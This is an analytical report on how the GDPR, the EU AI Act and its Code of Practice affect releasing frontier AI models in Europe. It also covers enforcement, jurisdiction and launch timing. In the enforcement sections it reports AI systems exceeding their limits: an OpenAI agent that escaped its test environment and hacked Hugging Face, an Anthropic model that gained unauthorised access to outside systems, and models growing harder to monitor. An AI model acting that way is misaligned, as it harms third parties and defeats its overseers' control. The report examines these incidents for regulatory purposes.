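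The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, considered the AI clause unnecessary because the 2024 opinion had already confirmed the point. They recommended that the clause, if kept, refer explicitly to the three-part test (joint opinion, quoted in PPC Land, *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*).

Member states then deleted the clause in April 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the deletion as final. The clause was still missing from the June compromise described in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). By October member states had restored it, and on 21 October the Council, which represents them, adopted it as Article 88bis in its negotiating position.

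noyb's *AI* (2026) calls Article 88bis "digital expropriation" and argues that it would automatically put AI companies' interests above people's rights. But KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade site's analysis, says that the balancing test would remain because it is part of the legal basis the article refers to. This second reading is more natural, and it would mean that the article mostly confirms what the EDPB and the Cologne court have already accepted. Courts might still take the new wording as a signal to favour developers when they weigh the interests.

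The Council's exception for sensitive data could matter more to release dates. It would allow sensitive information that ends up in training data incidentally. A company that found such information would have to delete it or, where that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This would resolve a problem the EDPB's opinion left open, that a single sensitive item can make a whole dataset unlawful.

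*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia opposed the Council's position, but the vote did not split neatly between privacy and industry interests. Germany had pushed for deeper cuts to the GDPR, including an exemption for certain companies, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Estonia had objected that a special rule for AI would end the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

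None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only then. One of Parliament's two lead negotiators, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand, rejects compromises on data protection, while the other, Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda". Ströbele Romero reported that they were still working through more than 1,500 amendments in October. A company planning a European launch in early 2027 will still have to work with the existing GDPR and the 2024 opinion.

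## What the AI Act asks of a company that releases a frontier model in the EU

The AI Act applies alongside the GDPR. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models cover how a company builds, tests and documents a model, whether or not it was trained on personal data. The Act has no licensing step. A company does its own testing and paperwork, releases the model when it is ready, and may then have to justify its work to the AI Office.

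### From training to release

A company that wants to sell a model in the EU must first work out which rules apply. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language or turn text into images or video, according to *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Steptoe. Any frontier model easily meets both criteria.

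Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk. The definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks of large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society that are specific to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand AI chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days.

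A company can contest the presumption, but its arguments must be based on what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The company must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

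The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires the laboratory to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that has booked the chips for a very large training run knows early that its model will meet the threshold, so our laboratory would notify in the winter, many months before launch. The Commission has no deadline for replying, and the company does not have to wait for an answer.

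The documents come next. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires four things of every company that provides a general-purpose model:

- technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, with the evaluation results, which it gives to the AI Office on request;
- information for downstream companies, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do and can meet their own duties;
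- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs by rights holders who don't want their work mined for data;
- a public summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before the release.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model (RGPD's reproduction of the legal text, *Article 55*). It must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

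The AI Act sets few exact dates, but most of the duties begin when the model goes on the market, so the company must have prepared the documents and run the tests by then.

| Duty | By the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission* | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will qualify | Usually complete |
| EU representative (foreign companies) | Appoint one | Keep one in place |
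| Technical documentation | Draw it up | Update it and hand it over on request |
| Information for downstream companies | Have it ready | Update it |
| Copyright policy | Adopt it | Follow it in later data collection |
| Training-data summary | Publish it | Update it after further training |
| Evaluation and risk mitigation* | Test the model and reduce the risks found | Continue while the model is in use |
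| Security* | Protect the model and its hardware | Continue |
| Incident reporting* | Set up a process | Report each serious incident |

*Only for models with systemic risk.

For models that were already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act is worded generally and doesn't specify, for instance, which risks a company must test for or how soon "without undue delay" is. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, fills in many of these details for companies that sign it. Its transparency chapter contains a standard form for the technical documentation, and its copyright chapter sets rules for collecting data from the web. The safety and security chapter is by far the most demanding, but it applies only to models with systemic risk.

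Signatories to the safety chapter write a safety framework describing how they handle severe risks across all their models. In it, they must state in advance what level of risk they would accept, what would trigger stronger safeguards and who is responsible for the decision. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. A company releasing its first model in this tier must finalise its framework at least two weeks before the release.

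For each model the company also writes a safety and security report, which applies the framework to that model. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should have the report by the release date, but a company acting in good faith may send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 working days later. If the risk is unacceptable, signatories promise not to release the model until they have reduced it.

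The Code also gives signatories two days to report that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Its provisions on outside evaluators matter mainly to safety researchers.

Until European technical standards for general-purpose models are finished, companies may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signing the Code does not prove compliance, and only companies that follow the finished standards will receive the Act's formal presumption of conformity. A company that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which probably requires more explanation.

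### Who signed

Twenty-six companies were on the European Commission's first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. The Commission says in its FAQ on enforcement that most relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

Google signed with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals or the exposure of trade secrets could hold back the development and use of AI in Europe.

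Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The company said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

Meta refused the Code altogether. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His claim that it went beyond the Act has some basis, since the Code's list of four dangers and its two-day deadline do not appear in the Act. But a company that declines the Code must still meet every duty in the Act, with less guidance on how to do so. Kaplan's objection to the Code's extra demands therefore explains Meta's refusal better than his concern about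 legal uncertainty.

The large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were also absent from the first list.

### The open-source exemption

Companies that publish a model openly are exempt from two of the four general duties. They don't have to prepare technical documentation or information for downstream companies, but they still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

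To qualify, the company must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely. Many models described as open fail this test. Meta's Llama licences, for example, withheld the multimodal models from EU companies and required very large firms to ask for separate permission.

The Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk, so providers of open frontier models formally have all the same duties as providers of closed ones.

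Meta's releases in October 2026 show that the open-source exemption has little effect at the frontier. Three days after launching Muse Wonder as a closed model, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a less capable model for coding and agents. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited safety and capability as reasons why "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models". Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, pointed out that the exemption is based on the same distinction between less capable models and the most powerful ones.

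The match may be a coincidence. Muse Wonder seems very likely to fall in the systemic-risk tier, in which case Meta would owe the same documents whether the model was open or closed. Muse Spark Open qualifies for the exemption only if it falls outside that tier and has a sufficiently free licence. Even then, Meta would avoid only two sets of documents, of a kind it has to prepare for its closed models anyway.

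The systemic-risk duties could still favour closed models in another way, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or suspend an account when it discovers a new danger. Once people have downloaded the weights, it can do neither, so it has to be much surer of its safeguards before release. Wang did cite safety, but this problem exists with or without the AI Act, and competitors can also copy a model whose weights are public.

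### What the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Commission proposed together with the GDPR amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement of the Act began. It did not change the classification rules, the duties of model providers, the Commission's powers over those providers or the fines.

Most of the delays in the package apply to rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. These rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Paul Weiss told clients to treat the package as "a modest delay and clarification" for high-risk activities.

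Some of the changes affect frontier AI companies. The Commission no longer needs a formal legal act to approve a code of practice and instead publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office must receive enough resources for its work. It also became the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, a group that should include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before, the AI Office could have supervised a company's model while a national authority supervised its app.

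For those products, the AI Office gained powers that it lacks over models. It can enter a company's premises in the EU and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. A company avoids these powers if it sells only the model in the EU and not the product.

A new ban could affect image and video tools. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer a system that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable safeguards. A company might now have a legal reason to delay the European release of an image feature with weak filters. This rule, too, covers products rather than the models inside them.

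### What the AI Office can do

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through the AI Office. This removes one cause of the GDPR delays, because no national authority can object to its decisions on a model or open a rival case under the same rules. The Commission's enforcement powers have been in force since 2 August 2026.

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can start by asking the company for documents. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

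If a company's answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Article 92* allows it to demand access through an API or other technical means, and to ask for source code. It can also use this power to investigate a systemic risk when it doesn't suspect the company of breaking any rule.

The European Commission's strongest power is to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Article 93* also lets it ask a company to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation. The law calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. A company can also offer commitments during talks, which the Commission may make binding. A recall would work for a model on the company's own servers, but for an open-weight model it could only stop official downloads.

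Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Meta, the maximum based on 2024 turnover would have been nearly $5 billion, somewhat less than under the GDPR. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

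The AI Act's article on evaluations does not provide for evaluating models before release and does not oblige a company to postpone a launch until the AI Office has finished an evaluation. Some press reports gave the impression that the Commission now vets models in advance. Stan (2026), for example, reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models before release.

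### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU and profits from their need for help, but it also saw the process first-hand. He described supervision before August as very cooperative and thought the requests showed that the AI Office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

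More than 30 companies received requests, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two tracks. One dealt with the safety of the most advanced models, and the other with copyright and transparency. The second went mainly to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a training-data summary.

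In early August AIAL found 39 summaries and judged that 20 further models should have had one. It found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL acknowledged that this may be lawful if Sol is a version of Luna, so the count of 20 depends partly on what counts as a separate model.

The published summaries were often of little use. AIAL mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The template includes a question about which web domains a company has crawled, but no company had named specific sites, so a newspaper would learn little from a summary about whether a model was trained on its articles.

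Safety incidents soon drew more attention than paperwork. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

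On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to get their models under control. He called the AI Act "fully enforced" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the two incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' reporting. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents of this kind. In November the Commission asked for further details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that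 new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

By early December the Commission had apparently not fined a company, begun a formal evaluation or restricted a model under these powers. This fits the approach described in its FAQ, which is to start with technical talks with companies and use formal powers when talks are not enough.

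Critics consider this too gentle. In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if needed, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The criticism is fair, because a laboratory decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, then runs its own tests and writes its own report. An authority that only asks questions would struggle to spot a careful omission.

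### Whether the Act has delayed a release

No public evidence firmly links a frontier model's late release or absence in the EU to the AI Act. This is true of both GovAI's count, which runs to May 2026, and the less complete records since then.

OpenAI reportedly blamed the Act for delaying a product, ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in Europe. The Act's ban on inferring emotions did not stop the launch, because it did not apply until February 2025, more than three months after Europeans got the feature. OpenAI may have wanted time to study the coming rule.

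Meta is the most likely case of a delay since then, because it refused to sign the Code and opened its API preview only in the United States. Releasing the API in the EU would add one duty, which is to give downstream companies there information about the model. But if Meta AI users in the EU already had Muse Spark 1.1, Meta had already placed the model on the market and owed most of the other duties, so withholding the API would have saved it little work. Meta has given no public reason that settles whether the Act caused a delay, and companies often launch new services in their home market first.

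Releases that went ahead are better evidence of whether companies wait until they fully comply. Models without training-data summaries were on sale in the EU in August, which suggests that their developers did not wait. Some may have believed that they needed no summary, and others may have expected no penalty, but the lack of a summary did not keep their models out. Enforcement doesn't seem to have changed this for OpenAI, since European firms can buy its GPT-6.2 Astra through Microsoft's cloud.

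The extra work also appears modest for the largest laboratories. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft of the code's safety chapter with public documents from over a dozen companies. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. A company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results can reuse much of that work to comply with the code. However, the comparison covered written policies in mid-2025, which companies may not follow in practice. Five is also less than half of the companies compared, so many would still have new work to do.

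A smaller or less prepared company might well hesitate to launch in the EU, because it could face a large fine for getting the paperwork wrong and a later launch would give it more time to prepare. A company that launches a new model every few weeks also has to decide each time whether it needs a new summary and a new safety report. Neither problem has visibly delayed a frontier model so far, but the Commission has had its powers for only four months, and a first large fine could change how companies weigh the risk.

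Comparing release dates in Europe and America also misses delays that affect both equally. A laboratory that needs three more weeks to finish its safety tests for the AI Office may postpone the launch everywhere, because a single worldwide release date is simpler. The model would then count as on time in Europe. Only the companies' internal schedules could show how often this happens. Outsiders have trouble establishing even basic facts. When journalists asked in September which versions of the models were available in the EU, the Commission declined to comment.

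## Whether a model kept out of the EU escapes the AI Act

Most of a developer's obligations under the AI Act depend on whether its model is available in the EU, so a company that keeps a model out entirely usually has no obligations for it. It is less clear whether the Act applies when a company uses the model internally, shares it with a few partners, or lets others build it into products that reach Europe.

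### What counts as placing on the market

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act sets no minimum number of customers and doesn't require a public launch. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of ways to do this, including supplying the model through an API, a cloud service, a public download site or a web chatbot, or copying it onto a customer's own machines. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

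A model is placed on the EU market if it is supplied there through even one route. If the rules had applied in March 2024, the API alone would have placed Claude 3 Opus on the EU market, ten weeks before Europeans could use it in Anthropic's app. The Act applies wherever the developer is based, so a San Francisco company that sells a model in Lisbon is bound by it just as a Paris company would be.

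A separate rule covers AI systems, meaning a model together with the interface, tools and other software around it. It applies the Act to companies outside the EU that provide or use an AI system if the system's output is used in the EU. Lawmakers wanted, among other things, to stop organisations from sending European data abroad for processing and taking the results back. According to *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing for AI companies by the law firm Slaughter and May, the rule could reach much further, and a single piece of content generated in the United States and shared on social media in the EU might bring the system's provider within the Act.

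The European Commission has tried to limit when the AI Act's transparency obligations apply. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not alone trigger" them. Slaughter and May point out that it is still unclear how a company would prove a use was unauthorised.

This rule has no equivalent for models. A company that blocks its image generator in Europe could therefore have to meet the Act's labelling duties for pictures that end up there, but it would have no duties under the Act for the underlying model.

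The Act also excludes some research and testing. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model when used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

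These rules give the following likely answers in five cases.

| Case | Who owes the duties for the model? |
|---|---|
| Blocked in the EU on every route | Nobody |
| Licence excludes the EU, but a company builds the model into a European product | The developer, unless its exclusion is clear and complete; then the downstream company |
| Used only inside the laboratory | Disputed |
| Shared with a few approved European organisations | Probably the developer |
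| Blocked in the EU, but used from abroad on European systems | Probably nobody |

### A model blocked on every route

A developer that does not supply a model to anyone in the EU does not have to write technical documentation for it, publish a training-data summary or send the AI Office a safety report. The AI Office also cannot demand documents, test the model or ask for a recall, because it has these powers only over providers.

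Some Europeans will use a VPN to get around the block. This probably does not place the model on the EU market, because the definition depends on the company supplying the model, and a company that refuses European customers is trying not to supply it there. It is unclear how much the company must do to keep them out. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing or examples promote those uses. The draft concerns uses rather than locations, but the same reasoning would count against a company whose terms exclude Europe while it advertises there and accepts European bank cards. A company that checks customers' locations and payment methods would be much safer.

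The duty to notify the Commission of a very large model can arise before training starts. A company that has decided never to launch in the EU can argue that it will never be a provider and need not notify. A company that plans to launch in America first and decide about Europe later cannot argue this as easily. The AI Office had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, found no significant explanation in the final text. An undecided company would be wise to notify, since the notice requires little more than an estimate of training compute and the Commission can fine a provider for failing to send one.

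Withdrawing a model from the EU does not undo its placing on the market. A company that sold a model in the EU in May and blocked access to it there in June has been its provider since May, although the guidelines don't specify which duties continue once nobody in the EU can use it.

### A model whose licence excludes the EU

Suppose an American laboratory releases a model only outside the EU, and another company builds it into an app that it sells in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model is on the EU market as soon as the app is. The laboratory is normally the model's provider, even if it has never dealt with a European customer.

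The exception applies if the laboratory has ruled out, "in a clear and unequivocal way", any distribution or use of its model in the EU, including building it into AI systems intended for that market. The company that made the app then becomes the provider of the model inside it. This applies only when the laboratory first supplies that company outside the EU. If the laboratory supplies it on the EU market, the laboratory is the provider. Orrick notes that the Commission added the exception after consulting on a draft.

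Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 shows how difficult the test can be to meet. Whether the licence bars a company from using the multimodal models depends on where the company is based, not where it sells its product. A company based in Seattle has full rights under the licence and can sell an app containing one of these models in Madrid, where an exception for end users lets people use it.

Under the guidelines, Meta has therefore probably not excluded the model from the EU market, so it would be the provider of the model inside the Seattle company's app. To pass the provider's duties to that company, Meta would have had to forbid all licensees, wherever they are based, from building the model into products for Europe.

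The case of a German company that used the model in breach of the licence would be harder to decide. Meta could argue that it had clearly excluded this use, because it refused such companies any rights. But under the guidelines, the test is whether the developer excluded the EU market as a whole, and Meta left part of it open. Either way, the German company would have no licence and might also be responsible for the model under the Act.

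The Commission says that uploading a model to a public site for download in the EU places it on the EU market. A developer that forbids Europeans to use its model but lets them download it has therefore hardly excluded them unequivocally.

A downstream company that does become the provider takes on duties it may be unable to fulfil. It has to describe how someone else trained and tested the model, and publish a summary of training data it has never seen. If the model has systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it and reduce its risks. The open-source exemption would not help, because a licence that shuts out Europeans does not qualify for it. The guidelines allow checks on who downloads a model only if those checks do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

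A company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification, although the full safety duties apply if the original has systemic risk. The guidelines set no similar limit for companies that become providers because the developer excluded the EU. Shifting the duties to such companies is therefore more likely to discourage them from using the model than to produce useful documents about it.

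The timing could also hurt the downstream company. If a model from 2024 first reaches Europe inside a product in late 2026, on the Commission's reading it is placed on the market only then. The Act gives providers of older models until August 2027 to comply, but whoever counts as this model's provider would not get that extra time.

### A model used only inside the laboratory

Laboratories often use their best models internally before releasing them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before launching it, and cites an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models are about two months ahead of the public ones. California's law on frontier models explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but the AI Act has no such clause.

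The most straightforward argument for covering internal models comes from the Commission's list of examples. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that let an unreleased model decide which European accounts to close would probably meet the second condition. A model that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe is harder to judge. It seems essential if the laboratory could no longer maintain the chatbot without it, but may be merely useful if engineers could do the same work more slowly.

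Pistillo makes a broader argument in three steps:

1. A laboratory rarely uses a bare model. It connects the model to tools, code and computing power, which makes the combination an AI system.
2. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service, and this includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU.
3. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market.

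If all three steps hold, the model duties apply even if nobody outside the company has used the model. Pistillo also argues from the law's purpose that if the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would regulate weaker technology but not the most capable.

The narrower reading relies on the wording of the articles. Article 2 covers companies that place models on the market, and uses the phrase "putting into service" only for AI systems, though the lawmakers could easily have applied it to models too. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release.

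The third step is hard to reconcile with Recital 97 itself, which exempts purely internal processes. Almost every internal process runs a model inside some kind of system, so if building such a system counted as placing the model on the market, little of the exemption would remain. Pistillo also considers treating any supply of a model to a company's own staff as placing it on the market, but acknowledges that this would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

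The broader argument also does not cover a system that only staff in California use, because that system is not in service "in the Union". Pistillo's examples involve employees in European offices, or research results that an American laboratory shares with those employees. On this reading, a company could avoid the duties by withholding the model from its European staff.

A laboratory could also claim that its internal work falls under the Act's exemption for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because it covers only models developed specifically for science and used for nothing else. The Act does not define scientific research, so he borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH treats work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, and scaling up production as product development. By analogy,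 a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study it would be exempt, but a model that helps build the next commercial model would not.

A company could instead draw an analogy with the GDPR, whose recitals give scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. That reading would exempt more of a laboratory's work, although the Act would still require research to be the model's only purpose.

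The narrower reading is more convincing for a model that only American staff use for research. The broader reading is stronger when an internal model helps run a service for Europeans, because the Commission's guidelines directly support it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, calls internal models "not obviously within the scope" of the Act but sets out four readings under which the Act could cover them.

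Whether the Act covers models kept out of the EU has become a more urgent question since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume the Act doesn't apply to models they keep in-house. This is good advice for a company's lawyers, but the AI Office might still lose if the question went to court.

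If the company later releases the model in the EU, the dispute is mainly about when its obligations under the Act begin. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run, and expects the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess that risk throughout the model's life.

### Trusted access with a few European members

Giving even one European company access through a trusted access programme probably places the model on the EU market. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, and the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include providing it through an API and copying it onto a customer's own machines. The developer would then have to meet all the Act's obligations for model providers, including those for systemic risk if the model is classified as posing it.

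It seems doubtful that the testing exclusion would cover Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Claude Mythos, once European members join. The developer could object that the partners are only testing an unreleased model, and *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, suggests that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion. But partners used Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in widely used software, which is what the model was for. If that counts as testing, a company could keep a model in "testing" for years while its customers depended on it.

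The argument that there is no commercial activity is stronger for some Glasswing members than for others. It does not work for a bank that pays for access. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, joined Glasswing after weeks of petitioning Anthropic. Free access for a public agency might not be commercial, although the term is broad in EU product law and can cover free supply.

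If a multinational based in Seattle gets access and its security team in Munich uses the model, the developer may have supplied the model for use in the EU, even if it approved no European organisations. To be sure of staying outside the Act, a developer would have to restrict where its partners use the model as well as which organisations it admits.

The Act thus gives a developer some reason to exclude Europeans from a programme meant to help defenders prepare for new attacks. That reason does not seem to have been decisive with Mythos, since ENISA gained access.

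### A blocked model used from abroad on European systems

A hacker outside the EU could use an American model to attack a hospital in Lyon, even if the model's developer blocks every user in Europe. CMS considers it unclear whether this would bring the model within the Act. The model's commands would take effect on a computer in the EU, so someone could argue that the system's output is "used" there. But the developer would not have authorised the attack, and the Commission's transparency guidelines suggest that unauthorised use alone is not enough.

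Even if the output rule applied, it would achieve little in this case. It covers AI systems rather than models, so it would not require the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks or report the attack to the AI Office. Most duties for systems concern matters such as labelling AI-generated content and high-risk uses like recruitment, which have little to do with hacking. Criminal law would still apply to the attacker.

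The answer can differ for legitimate work. If a security company in Boston runs the model to analyse a European client's network and sends the client a report, the output is used in the EU. The output rule may then apply to the system, but the model has still not been placed on the EU market. If the company instead sells the client a scanning tool that contains the model, it places both the tool and the model on the EU market, and the developer's exclusion clause determines who is responsible for the model.

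OpenAI was running the models itself during the Hugging Face intrusion, so no hostile customer was involved. OpenAI said the internal model had the "broadest" role, which suggests that other models were involved too. If any of those were on sale in the EU, OpenAI owed the systemic-risk duties for them, however the dispute over internal models ends.

### What withholding does to oversight

A developer that withholds a model from the EU can put it outside the AI Office's authority without protecting Europeans from it. The AI Office might learn about a dangerous capability only after someone outside the EU had used it against a European target. Even then, the office would have no right to test the model or see the developer's own tests.

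The Code of Practice gives the AI Office some indirect information about unreleased models. Companies that sign its safety chapter must report how they have used a released model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also outline how they plan to develop that model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A report on a public model may therefore reveal that a stronger internal one exists, but it would not contain the internal model's test results. Meta did not sign and has not promised to report any of this.

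*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the term "avoision" for conduct that obeys a law's wording while defeating its purpose, and lists keeping a technology off the EU market as one possible strategy. It cites estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and add up to 17% to development costs. The first figure is tiny for a frontier laboratory. A company would have to weigh even the 17% against losing all European sales, so escaping the Act is rarely a good reason to withhold a model that Europeans would pay for. Keeping a model internal for longer, or describing its use as research, is more tempting because the company loses few or no European customers.

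Legal jurisdiction is not enough either, as open-weight models show. After DeepSeek's launch in January 2025, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations and Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights. CEPS wants the EU to give download platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub their own duties, and to build an AI Office that can test offensive cyber capabilities itself. Those measures would help with models that Europeans can obtain, but for a model on a private server in California, the EU would need either a clear rule on internal use or the developer's cooperation.

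## How companies decide when to launch in the EU

A company with a model or product ready for the United States can launch it in the EU at the same time or wait. Waiting means losing European income during the delay, while launching immediately means hurrying the compliance work and risking action by a regulator. Companies don't publish how they weigh the two and may never calculate it precisely, but the comparison helps explain why a company sells one product in Europe from the first day and holds back another.

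### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that waiting three months would lose a company €60 million in European income. Launching now would cost it €10 million, because its lawyers and engineers would have to finish their work sooner, and would carry a 5% chance of enforcement costing €600 million in fines, legal fees and lost sales. That risk costs €30 million on average, so launching now costs €40 million in total and the company launches. If the chance of enforcement were 10%, launching now would cost €70 million and the company would wait. The two options cost the same when the chance is about 8.3%.

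| Invented case | Income lost by waiting | Cost of going early | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service, 5% chance of enforcement | €60 million | €10 million + €30 million | Launch |
| Paid service, 10% chance | €60 million | €10 million + €60 million | Wait |
| Mostly free service, 5% chance | €20 million | €10 million + €30 million | Wait |

The chance of enforcement here means how much more likely enforcement is if the company launches now instead of three months later. Waiting reduces that risk only if the company uses the time to fix a compliance problem or the regulator clarifies the rules. Meta got such a clarification during its long pause over training data.

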